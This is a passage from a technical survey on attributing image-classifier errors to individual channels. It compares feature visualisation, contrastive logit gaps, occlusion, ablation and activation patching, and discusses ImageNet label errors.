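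This matters because the channel's response to the dog's ear has another possible explanation. Perhaps every pointed ear strongly excites channel 330, and evidence of a dog's muzzle normally cancels most of that excitation. If the muzzle was hard to see in this photograph, less of the excitation would be canceled. The ear would then have excited the channel just as other dogs' ears do, and the error would come from the missing inhibition. The researcher could compare $E^+$ and $E^-$ for this dog with those for correctly classified dogs. Hamblin and colleagues point out that superposition can also produce large opposing contributions, even from features unrelated to the channel, so the comparison needs some caution.

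### Synthesised images that take a different route

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a synthesised image can be entirely wrong about a channel. They built a small circuit around two existing units of GoogLeNet, $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to doughnuts. An added classifier gives $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for synthesised images. With a large constant $k$, the output of the circuit amounts to:

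$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

With $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 5$, the output is 5 for a photograph, where the doughnut term is zero, and 3 for a synthesised image, where the feather term is zero. Synthesising an image for this unit therefore produces a doughnut, even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs. When the researchers installed such circuits throughout the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 channels of a ResNet-50 layer produce nearly the same picture without changing accuracy.

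Nobody suspects VGG-16 of containing such a circuit, so the researchers also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They used its last layer, where each unit stands for one class, which makes it clear what the unit should respond to. For every earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations for a synthesised image of a class were to those for photographs of that class. They scaled this similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0. A synthesised image of a cat activated the cat unit, but its activations in those layers were about as different from a cat photograph's as a pizza photograph's were.

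The scores rose in the last third, and synthesised images of hidden channels might do better than those of whole classes. Still, the result is a good reason to follow the researchers' advice to use synthesised images for exploring a network and not for confirming a hypothesis. The result applies much less to the cats' ears of channel 330, since those are patches from real photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues warn that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit.

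Their scale would also help compare channel 330's inputs for the dog's ear with its inputs for cats' ears, because a raw similarity of 0.6 could be high or low for conv3_3. The similarity between two cats' ears would set the score of 1, and the similarity between a cat's ear and an unrelated patch would set 0. A score near 1 for the dog's ear would mean that the lower layers treated it much like a cat's, which is close to what "mistook" should mean.

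### Annotators who did not know the answer

The most direct test of pattern-reading on errors comes from Wong and colleagues. They wanted to know whether people could recognise, in a misclassified photograph, the feature responsible for the error. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples and replaced its decision layer with a sparse one, which draws on about 39 features per class instead of 2,048. For each error, they scored every feature by how much more it contributed to the predicted class $p$ than to the true class $y$:

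$$d_k = (w_{kp} - w_{ky})\,\bar{F}_k$$

Setting the single highest-scoring feature to zero corrected 5,673 errors, or 26% of all errors. The researchers randomly selected 1,330 of these misclassified photographs and showed each to five annotators with two synthesised patterns, without giving the true or predicted class. One pattern belonged to the feature that most favoured the true class. The other was equally likely to belong to the feature behind the error or to a randomly chosen feature. Annotators marked every pattern that matched the photograph, choosing at least one, and said which matched better.

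| Second pattern | Annotators saw it in the photograph | It matched better than the true class's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Feature behind the error | 70.70% | 60.12% |
| Random feature | 16.63% | 10.58% |

This is the best evidence that patterns can explain errors. The annotators couldn't look for catlike things because nobody had told them the answer was "cat", and the low figures for random features show that they didn't see patterns everywhere. In most photographs, they even judged the wrong class's pattern to be the better match, consistent with the network's error.

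In about 29% of the photographs, annotators marked only the true class's pattern and didn't see the pattern of the feature behind the error. Removing that feature corrected the answer, so it mattered in these photographs, but its pattern didn't help annotators see why. Either the feature had responded to something that its strongest pattern doesn't show, or the pattern was too hard to read. In roughly another 11%, annotators saw both patterns but thought the true class's matched better. The error feature's pattern may have been accurate there, and the network may have weighed the evidence differently from a person.

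The 70% success rate may not hold for other errors, because the experiment covered only errors that depend on one feature. Those make up 26% of this network's errors, so Wong and colleagues have shown a decisive and recognisable feature for about 18% of the total (70% of 26%). The experiment didn't test how readable the features are in the other errors. The network was also a favourable choice, since adversarial training tends to make synthesised patterns easier to read.

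The random control is somewhat lenient too. A feature picked at random from 2,048 was probably not very active in the photograph, so its pattern was unlikely to match. A harder control would use a feature that was just as active but had no part in the error. Annotators also judged whether the pattern matched the photograph, not whether it matched the place where the feature was active. To test this for channel 330, one could show people the dog's ear alongside patches from several channels active on it and ask which patches the ear resembles.

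In another of their experiments, people saw pictures of five important features for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for it. With the sparse decision layer, they were right 63% of the time, and 57% when the highest-scoring photograph belonged to a different class. With the standard layer, they were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When a network combines thousands of features for every class, as ordinary networks do, pictures of a few leading ones may be of little help in predicting what it will do.

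### Pictures made for a chosen class

Ju and colleagues try to make the patterns easier to read. Their debugging method, which finds the channels that an error depends on, comes with a way of drawing them called CLIP-Illusion. It synthesises an image that excites channel $k$ and also looks like a chosen class $c$, by minimising:

$$L = -(D_{\text{CLIP}} + \epsilon)\,(\alpha_k + \gamma S_c)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the channel's activation, $S_c$ is the logit of the class, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, keeps the class from dominating the channel. $D_{\text{CLIP}}$ measures how well the image matches a text that names the class, according to CLIP, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that makes the result depend less on CLIP. Finally, the method masks the regions where the channel is barely active.

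Looking at pictures for each class separately helps to distinguish a channel's meanings. For one polysemantic channel of ResNet-18, pictures for different classes showed long diagonal lines in bridges, round holes in a manhole cover and a saltshaker, and animal faces. An ordinary synthesised image would mix these.

The researchers asked 20 people without a background in deep learning and 8 computer-vision practitioners which pictures were easiest to understand. The pictures covered 20 random ImageNet classes and came from CLIP-Illusion, a version of it without the CLIP term, and the ordinary method. The practitioners chose CLIP-Illusion 80% of the time, the version without CLIP 16.25%, and the ordinary method 3.75%. The lay group chose them 42.70%, 39.89% and 17.42% of the time, respectively, so for this group most of the improvement came from naming the class and very little from CLIP.

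The study measures preference, and a picture that is easy to understand can still be misleading. Suppose the channel's activation is 5, the logit is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0, and the CLIP score is 0.3. The loss is $-0.3 \times 10 = -3$. If the picture becomes more typical of the class and the CLIP score rises to 0.4, the loss improves to $-4$, although the channel is no more active. The optimisation can therefore add things that people associate with the class but that have no effect on the channel.

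Ju and colleagues report that pictures for the ImageNet class "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" sometimes included Donald Trump's face next to an instrument. Masking the inactive regions reduces such additions, but it works less well when they overlap with what excites the channel. A slightly more catlike outline on an ear, for example, would also be much harder to notice than Trump's face.

The choice of class therefore matters a lot in an error trace. Drawing channel 330 for "cat" would almost guarantee a cat's ear, and would repeat the mistake of interpreting the channel with the answer already in mind. Drawing it for the correct class, "dog", is more useful, and is what Ju and colleagues usually do. If the picture showed a dog with pointed ears, it would suggest that the channel responds to pointed ears in dogs. A researcher should also draw a few random channels for "dog", to see how much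 of the picture comes from the class alone.

### Examples chosen by relevance, and pictures of this image

Activation is not the only way to rank photographs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes relevance maximisation, which ranks them by how much the channel contributed to a chosen prediction. For a photograph $x$ and a prediction $\theta$, the score adds up the relevance $R_i$ of the channel's positions, or takes the largest:

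$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

If relevance is measured as gradient times activation, a photograph with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 1, while one with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 2. The second ranks higher, even though it activates the channel much less. Ranking by relevance can therefore select examples from the middle of the channel's activation range, provided that the network used the channel in those examples.

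Ranking photographs by a channel's contribution can give a different order from ranking them by its average activation when the gradient varies between photographs, as it does in VGG-16. In the last layer of the simplest classifiers, the two orders are the same for a channel with a positive weight for the class.

Ranking all photographs by relevance to "cat", however, will probably put mostly cats at the top, so the list would show cats' ears even if the channel responded equally to the ears of foxes. Since relevance can be computed for any class, a researcher could instead rank only photographs of dogs by how much channel 330 contributed to "cat". The channel did most to push the highest-ranked dogs towards the wrong answer, so what they share describes the error better than anything in the cats' patches.

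All of these examples still come from other photographs. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, work from the activations of the photograph itself. They search for the smallest set of channels that preserves a class's score when the rest are suppressed. In one example from a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, 25 were enough. They then synthesise an image $I$ whose activations line up with the ones they kept:

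$$I^* = \arg\max_I\; \big(m \odot \Phi(x)\big)\cdot\Phi(I)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the layer's activations on the photograph, and $m$ is a mask with one value per channel, close to 1 for the kept channels and 0 for the others. Comparing the resulting image with one made from all the activations shows which details the kept channels carry. Because the activations come from this photograph, the resulting image reflects the levels the channels reached on it, not their maximum.

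The same method would work for channel 330, with a mask that keeps every other channel. If the dog's ear disappeared or changed shape without that channel, the channel was carrying information about the ear. If the ear stayed the same, other channels were carrying that information too. The images would still be synthetic, with all the problems of regularisation. Shu's inversions, made by a different method, also showed much of the scene whichever channel they started from. The researcher would therefore need to leave out other channels active on the ear for comparison, and show the pictures to someone who doesn't know that the network had answered "cat".

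## Does a large contribution to the wrong score make a channel the cause?

When VGG-16 labelled the dog "cat", channel 328 supplied 32.3% of the support for the wrong class. But the network would still have predicted "dog" if the dog logit had exceeded the cat logit. The error depends on the gap between the two logits, and a channel can supply much of the wrong score while adding little to that gap.

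### The gap between two logits

Suppose a linear decision layer receives only three channels, which respond to pointed ears, whiskers and muzzles. On a photograph of a dog, they contribute these amounts:

| Channel | To "cat" | To "dog" | Difference | Cat and dog logits without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 and 3.5 |
| Whiskers | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 and 8 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 3 | −2 | 9 and 5.5 |
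| Total | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | |

The ear channel supplies 60% of the cat score, but removing it still leaves "cat" ahead by 4 to 3.5, because pointed ears support "dog" almost as strongly. The whisker channel supplies half as much to "cat", yet removing it puts "dog" ahead by 8 to 7. Someone who traced only the cat score would therefore wrongly identify the ear channel as the cause.

For a predicted class $p$ and a true class $y$, the gap $D$ is the sum of the differences $d_k$ that Wong and colleagues used to choose which feature to remove:

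$$D = S_p - S_y = \sum_k d_k \qquad d_k = (w_{kp} - w_{ky})\,\bar{F}_k$$

Setting channel $k$ to zero changes the gap to $D - d_k$, so the true class scores higher than the predicted one only if $d_k$ is larger than $D$. Even then, a third class may have the highest score.

If the researcher sets the channel to its average $\mu_k$ instead, the new gap is:

$$D' = D - (w_{kp} - w_{ky})(\bar{F}_k - \mu_k)$$

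Suppose the whisker channel's average activation is half its activation on this photograph. Replacing its activation with the average lowers the gap by 1.25, and "cat" stays ahead by 0.25. The two replacements can give different results for the same channel because setting it to zero tests whether the answer depended on the channel being active at all, while setting it to its average tests whether the answer depended on the channel being more active than usual.

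Shares of a score have a further problem. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, point out that softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two classes:

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}})}}$$

The gap of 1.5 gives "cat" a probability of 82%. If a second network's ear channel added another 20 to the logit of every class on this photograph, all the probabilities would stay the same, but the channel's share of the cat logit would rise from 60% to 87% (26 of 30). A share that can rise this much without any change in the output is a poor measure of what caused the output. The differences $d_k$ don't have this problem, because whatever a channel adds to both logits cancels.

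### Estimating the gap further from the output

In earlier layers, no single weight connects a channel to a class, so researchers have to use the gradient of the gap:

$$d_k \approx \sum_{x,y} F_k(x,y)\,\frac{\partial (S_p - S_y)}{\partial F_k(x,y)}$$

Like a trace of the cat score, this takes one backward pass and is only approximate, because the gradient can change as the activation falls to zero. Suppose a later channel computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2)$ from an activation $h$ of 5. Its output is 3 and its gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 5. But setting $h$ to zero lowers the output by only 3, because the output is already zero when $h$ reaches 2.

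Subtraction can make such errors more serious. If the estimates of 6 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" could each be wrong by 10%, the difference could be anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1. Some of the errors probably cancel, since both logits depend on many of the same ReLUs. The high correlations that Cheng and colleagues found were for single scores, so they don't show how well gradients predict changes in the difference between two scores. The researchers could test this with the same ablations if they recorded both logits.

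### Methods that contrast two classes

Wang and Wang argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that explaining one class is not enough, because the features that matter for it may also matter for others. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) addresses questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?" It backpropagates gradients for that contrast to the last convolutional layer and averages them to weight the channels, as Grad-CAM does.

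The choice of what to subtract matters. Piland and colleagues tried the mean of all the other logits, the highest of them, and a smooth compromise between the two. They wanted to make it harder to train a network that produces misleading heat maps. On ordinary ImageNet networks, subtracting the mean could reproduce the usual Grad-CAM maps. That suits their purpose, but it also suggests that the mean is a poor choice for explaining an error. With 1,000 classes, the true class's logit has a weight of only 1/999 in the mean. To explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", it is better to subtract the dog logit alone.

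Starting from the probability instead of the logit also introduces a contrast, since the gradient of the softmax is:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial F} = p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F} - \sum_{j \neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial F}\right]$$

The contrast weights each rival class in proportion to its probability. If "cat" has 99%, "dog" has 0.2% and other classes share the remaining 0.8%, "dog" gets only 20% of the weight. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) found that when the runner-up had almost no probability, the contrastive and ordinary explanations looked the same. Confident errors are often the ones that most need explaining, so comparing the wrong class directly with the true class is safer.

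Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, look for a direction in a hidden layer that separates two classes. For each class, they take up to 60 images that the network assigns to it, whether or not the label agrees. They keep the activations at positions that contributed strongly to that class and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. For an activation vector $x$ at one position, the classifier computes:

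$$z = w \cdot x + b \qquad x' = \max(z, 0)\,x$$

The factor $z$ removes positions on the wrong side of the boundary and gives more weight to those far into the right side. The researchers then summarise the remaining activations as six concepts and illustrate each with crops from the dataset.

They tried this on two similar breeds, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky. When they explained each class separately, both sets of pictures showed mostly noses, eyes and ears, which didn't explain why the network chose one breed over the other. When they contrasted the two classes, three of the six malamute concepts showed dogs' feet on grass, grass, and what looked like the tops of human heads.

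To test the last of these, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person into 60 images that the network had classified as huskies. As a control, they pasted a black patch instead.

| Image | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The control shows that hiding part of the picture accounts for little of the change. The person came from a photograph classified as a malamute, though, so the crop may have contained other evidence for that breed. Using several people from unrelated photographs would be a better test.

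The researchers also moved the activations of one class along the direction towards another, tried ten distances, and kept the best result. This changed the answer to the intended class, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 34.3% of the pairs in a standard ResNet-50 and 79.5% in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. A direction can therefore separate two classes well without being effective at changing the network's answer. For error tracing, these methods produce a better list of candidates than tracing the wrong score does, but each candidate still needs to be tested.

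### What occlusion tests

Covering the dog's ear changed VGG-16's answer, but this can change the activation of every channel that responds to that region. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the ear's role in the error than for channel 330's.

The grey square also adds its own edges and colour to the picture, and it may hide evidence for the true class as well as for the wrong one. Covering regions of the same size elsewhere on the dog would show how much of the effect comes from covering any part of the dog.

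Occlusion works best when the network also detects evidence for the other class. Herdt and Otero Baguer studied a network that distinguishes two similar-looking skin tumours, trichoblastoma and basal cell carcinoma. Masking the 20% of pixels that most favoured trichoblastoma raised the average maximum probability of carcinoma from 0.013 to 0.408. Masking the strongest evidence for carcinoma in carcinoma images lowered the probabilities of both tumours. A failed occlusion test may therefore mean only that nothing else in the image supported the right answer.

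Fong and colleagues make occlusion more systematic by searching for the region of a given size that best preserves a class's score when the rest of the image is blurred. For one picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole picture, so some of the rest must have been lowering the score. Blurring the best 20% reduced the score about as much as blurring everything. They restrict the search to smooth masks because an unrestricted search often finds masks that act like adversarial examples. A search for a mask that corrects an error needs the same precaution.

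### What ablation tests

Ablation is the more direct test because it changes the channel itself. But whether it changes the label depends on how close the two classes' scores were. If "cat" leads "dog" by only 0.1, removing any channel that adds more than 0.1 to that lead puts "dog" ahead, and dozens of channels may add that much. It would be odd to call each of them the cause. The change in the lead is therefore more informative than the change in the label, especially when compared with the effect of removing other channels.

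The opposite problem occurs when either of two channels is enough to keep the wrong class ahead. Suppose two ear channels each add 1.5 to the gap and everything else subtracts 1, so "cat" leads by 2. Removing either channel leaves "cat" ahead by 0.5, but removing both puts "dog" ahead by 1. Each channel therefore fails the test on its own, even though the pair matters.

In this example, removing the first ear channel doesn't change the second. Removing a channel from an ordinary convolutional network can't affect others in the same layer, because they depend only on earlier layers, but it can change channels in later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in a different kind of network by removing one attention head and tracking the neurons in the final layer. Roughly 60% of them barely changed their effect on the output, and the other 40% changed at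 least somewhat. Compensation can therefore be spread too widely for a researcher to find by looking at a few channels.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account of what such compensation is. They varied the signal in an important neuron of a language model gradually, on a scale $\lambda$ where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between a true and a false statement, and −1 swaps the two. Over this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed roughly a straight line:

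$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. The component contributes −0.5 normally and +1 when $\lambda$ is zero. If the important neuron itself adds 3, removing it lowers the total by only 1.5. The later component was already offsetting half of the neuron's contribution, and removing the neuron also removes that offset, which looks as if the component were compensating for the loss.

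Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the neuron. The researchers selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. It is also unknown whether image classifiers follow the same law.

However, their method is easy to apply to channel 330. A researcher could lower its activation on the dog's ear in steps and record the gap at each one. If the gap closes steadily at activations that ordinary dogs produce, that is much more convincing than a single run at zero. If the answer changes only near zero, and the channel's activation is never that low on real dogs, the test may have put the network in a state that no photograph produces.

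Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, test directly whether the damage comes from losing information or just from disturbing the network. In image classifiers built from blocks, they replace a block's output with its average, which changes the signal that later layers receive. For comparison, they add the same change with its channels shuffled, so that it has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed.

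In the smallest version of MambaVision, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy over 50,000 images by almost the same amount. Averaged over blocks, the difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change for a single block, so the test can detect lost information. Part of the reason for the MambaVision result is that removing one of its blocks does little damage.

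For a single channel, the nearest equivalent is to make an equally large change to other channels in the same layer at the same positions. If removing channel 330 narrows the gap by 2 and most of these changes also narrow it by about 2, the photograph's scores are easily changed and the effect is not specific to channel 330. If the other changes typically narrow it by 0.1, the effect is specific to channel 330.

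Kousar and Zia also removed all the blocks of one type together. This did 3.7 to 8.4 times the summed damage from removing each block alone, and far more damage than shuffled changes of the same size. A group of channels may therefore matter even if removing each one alone has little effect.

### What patching tests

Activation patching replaces a channel's activations with those from another run of the same network. Because the new values come from a real image, each one is plausible for that channel, but their combination with the other channels' activations may not be.

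An adversarial example suits this test well, because the original photograph provides a correctly classified copy with everything in the same place. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a course project at Stanford, altered 256 photographs so that GoogLeNet misclassified them. They then patched in the original activations one channel at a time. If $\Delta$ is the true class's logit minus the wrong class's, the effect of a patch is:

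$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the original difference, and 0 means it changes nothing. Suppose $\Delta$ is 6 for the original and −4 for the altered copy. A patch that raises the copy's $\Delta$ to −2 has an effect of 0.2, but the network still gives the wrong answer.

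In Rathi and Yu's experiments, the best single channel for each photograph had an effect averaging 0.200 above the mean over all channels. It stood out clearly, but restored only about a fifth of the difference. Small groups of channels reached 0.261 on average, although one group restored the label "wooden spoon", with 99.83% confidence, to a picture that the network had labelled "ox". Rathi and Yu concluded that the adversarial effect is localised in one neuron or a small circuit, which seems too strong given that most of the difference usually remained.

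The best channel also varied, with 184 different channels for the 256 photographs. Even when the researchers used the same original photograph and changed only the wrong label they were targeting, they found 54 different best channels. A channel that matters for one error may therefore be irrelevant to another, even when the picture looks the same.

A patch that restores the answer shows that the new activations are sufficient, given everything else in the image, but not that no other patch would work. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) makes this point about a network that recognises speech, and adds that a successful patch doesn't identify where the disturbance first became causal. In a network like VGG-16, replacing every channel of a layer always restores the original answer, because the later layers receive no other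 input. A successful patch is therefore better evidence about particular channels when it replaces fewer of them.

Patching also commonly succeeds only in part. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), researchers patched vision transformers that count objects. In one picture, patching in a missing rectangle raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to the correct 3. In another, with four objects, the same kind of patch gave a count of 2 in some layers and only 1 in later ones. A patch that fails in one layer doesn't rule out that the same information is present elsewhere in the model.

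A misclassified photograph usually has no matching version that the network classifies correctly. Activations from a photograph of another dog will reflect an ear in a different place, and perhaps of a different size. But for the dog that VGG-16 classified as a cat, Cheng and colleagues already had a suitable second image, the same photograph with the ear covered, which the network classified correctly.

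A researcher could patch channel 330's activations from the covered photograph into the run on the original. Covering the ear moved the gap between "cat" and "dog" by at least 5.2. If the shift was exactly 5.2 and the patch lowered the gap by 1.3, the channel would account for a quarter of the ear's effect. This test measures how much of the ear's effect passes through the channel, which neither occlusion nor ablation does alone.

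### How patching a direction can mislead

Patching can also replace only a subspace of the activations, meaning one or more directions that combine several channels. Kousar and Zia cite research on language models in which such a patch changed the output through a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carried the feature.

Three channels are enough to show how this happens. Suppose their activations are (1, 1, 0) on a correctly classified dog and (0, 0, 0) on a misclassified one. The next layer calculates the evidence for "dog" as:

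$$e = h_1 + 2h_3$$

Channel 1 provides the evidence for the wrong class. Channel 2 also responds to the correctly classified dog, but its activation doesn't affect the next layer. Channel 3 could affect the answer but doesn't activate on either photograph.

Now the researcher patches the direction (0, 1, 1), which combines channels 2 and 3. The correctly classified dog has half a unit of this direction, so the misclassified dog's activations become (0, 0.5, 0.5). The evidence for "dog" rises from 0 to 1, its value on the correctly classified dog. The whole effect comes from channel 3, which neither photograph had activated. Channel 1 hasn't changed, even though the patch looks completely successful.

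Patching the channels one at a time avoids this mistake. Replacing channel 1 restores the evidence, while replacing channel 2 or channel 3 doesn't. This is an advantage of channels over learned directions, including those that Herdt and Otero Baguer use to shift activations. Someone who patches a direction should also patch its parts separately and check whether the result relies on activity that real images don't produce.

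### The shark that became a killer whale

A case from Levin and colleagues shows that a convincing explanation can be incomplete. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a great white shark "killer whale". The photograph also contained a seal and a boat.

The researchers selected the ten filters with the highest standardised saliency and looked for the pixels that drove it. They made a copy $s'_F$ of the saliency profile $\hat{s}$ in which the ten filters' values were 100 times larger, then calculated how strongly each pixel affected the distance between the two profiles:

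$$M_F = \left|\nabla_x\, D_C(\hat{s}, s'_F)\right|$$

Here $D_C$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity. The resulting map highlighted both the seal and the boat. The obvious explanation was that the network confused the seal with a killer whale.

When the researchers masked the seal, the probability of "killer whale" fell and the probability of "great white shark" rose, but the network still classified the image as "killer whale". When they masked the most salient areas on their map, the classification changed to "great white shark". Extending the mask to less salient areas raised the probability of the correct class further, while masking non-salient parts, such as a person or some of the water, made the error worse.

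They then pasted the seal and boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network may associate killer whales with a combination of sea creatures and man-made structures. ImageNet's photographs of killer whales often include structures that resemble the boat.

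The pasting test is valuable because it adds the suspected cause to photographs that the network had classified correctly. The effect was consistent but small, so something else in the original photograph probably contributed to the error. Because the researchers pasted the seal and boat together, the test doesn't show whether the network responds to the combination or mainly to the boat. Pasting each one separately, with a plain patch as a control, would distinguish these possibilities.

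Even this careful case provides little evidence about the ten filters. The filters' saliency fell by up to 80% as the researchers masked more of the salient areas, and the researchers take this as confirmation that those areas caused it. But saliency shrinks in every filter as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, so a large fall would be likely even if the ten filters had no special role. The masking and pasting tests changed only the image, so they support a claim about the seal and boat rather than the filters.

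The seal explanation was persuasive because the seal was in the picture, it resembled the wrong class, and the map highlighted it. The explanation was partly right, since masking the seal reduced the error, but it took the occlusion test to show that the seal wasn't enough to explain the misclassification. The cat's-ear explanation passed that test. Levin and colleagues also found that masking a dog's ears in other photographs helped the network identify the correct breed, so ears are at least a plausible cause.

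### Tests that would justify blaming a channel

For one misclassified photograph, a researcher could proceed in this order:

1. Measure the gap between the predicted and true logits, and rank the channels by their contribution to it. This replaces a ranking by share of the wrong score.
2. Ablate the leading channel on this photograph, both at zero and at its average, and record the gap and the new label. Lower the activation in steps as well, to see whether the answer changes within the range that real images of the true class produce.
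3. Make equally large changes to other channels at the same positions. The suspect should close the gap by clearly more than most of them do.
4. Cover the region where the channel was active, and cover similar regions elsewhere as a control. If only the suspected region matters, patch the channel's activations from the covered image into the original run and measure how much of the region's effect they account for.
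5. Put the channel's activations from the misclassified photograph into correctly classified photographs of the true class, at matching positions. If the wrong class gains consistently, the channel's effect isn't peculiar to one picture.
6. Remove the channel together with others that contribute to the gap in the same region. If the group closes the gap much further than the channel alone, the group is the better explanation.

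The second and third tests matter most. If reducing a channel's activation to a realistic level corrects the answer, and comparable changes elsewhere don't, it is fair to say that the channel caused this error, in the sense that the network would have answered correctly had the channel been less active. If the reduction closes a third of the gap without changing the answer, the channel contributed to the error, but calling it "the cause" would be an exaggeration. If reducing the channel alone doesn't correct the answer but reducing the whole group does, the researcher should attribute the error to the group.

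## Is the fault in the channel, the image, the label or the training data?

Even if these tests all show that channel 330 caused the error, the channel may have responded to this ear just as it responds to any pointed ear. Before calling it faulty, a researcher has to know what else is in the photograph, whether the label is right, and what data the network learned from.

### What a trace looks like for different kinds of error

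Levin and colleagues explored different kinds of error by masking the 5% of pixels that most affected a photograph's salient filters. They kept the errors where masking raised the network's confidence in the true class by at least 25%. In many of these errors, the network had named a second object in the photograph.

For example, a photograph labelled "dog" might also show a cat, and the network might answer "cat". The trace could well lead to channel 330, which responds to the cat's ear. The channel's top patches, its contribution and the effect of removing it could all match those for the misclassified dog. The main difference would be that the contribution map peaks on the cat. Removing the channel could change the answer to "dog" and seem to confirm a fault, even though nothing in the network has gone wrong.

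When features of the labelled object cause the error, the map peaks on that object instead. For instance, masking the spots on a ray helped the network distinguish types of ray. But a channel that detects spots is working normally when it responds to them on the wrong type of ray, so the fault may be in a later layer that gives spots too much weight.

The features are more clearly at fault when they contradict what a person can see in the image. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) altered photographs adversarially and used a second model to predict attributes from the classifier's features. For a painted bunting, the predicted attributes included a red belly and a blue head. After the alteration, they included a white belly and a white head, which fit the classifier's wrong answer, "herring gull". The belly still looks red to a person,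 so the features are wrong about this bird. Ordinary photographs rarely provide such a clear standard for judging the features.

In a background error, the map peaks outside the labelled object. A water channel that is active on water has responded correctly, even if the network wrongly predicts "waterbird". To test whether surroundings matter in general, Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and collected its errors on the other half. They masked the most salient areas but left the labelled object uncovered. On average, confidence in the true class rose and confidence in the wrong class fell. Both changes were statistically significant, whereas masking the same number of random pixels outside the object had no significant effect. This is better evidence than a single case like the shark and the killer whale. However, the surroundings include other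 objects as well as scenery, so the test doesn't separate background errors from second-object errors.

In the last example, the network's answer describes the picture better than the label does. Masking the top 5% of pixels "corrected" this error too, presumably by hiding the evidence for the better answer. A trace of such an error looks like the trace of a correct answer because the network's answer is correct. Occlusion and ablation can't reveal the faulty label, because both measure success by whether the network's answer matches the label.

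### How many ImageNet errors are real mistakes

Levin and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate kinds of error, so the examples don't show how common each kind is. Measuring that requires checking the labels.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a team of seven trained annotators. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, and the two species look nearly identical to non-experts. The researchers confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A network that predicted "sidewinder" would have been right but counted as wrong.

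Other estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of just over 5.8%, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a figure of about 20%.

Wrong labels are more common among misclassified images than among all images, because a network that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image counts as wrong. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* with the labels from Volkov and colleagues. A single ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images by Guo's count. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Researchers who choose to trace the errors that persist across classifiers are therefore especially likely to pick mislabelled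 images.

These figures are approximate. The study is a single-author preprint, and AI coding agents ran its analyses under the author's direction. Using an older relabelling raises the 61% to 69%, and the two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right.

Still, in the repairs described earlier, Shah and colleagues found a correcting edit for each error a ResNet-50 made on this validation set. If a similar share of those errors came from wrong labels, about 28% of the edits made the network agree with a wrong label. In those cases, the removed filters may have been the ones that supported the correct class.

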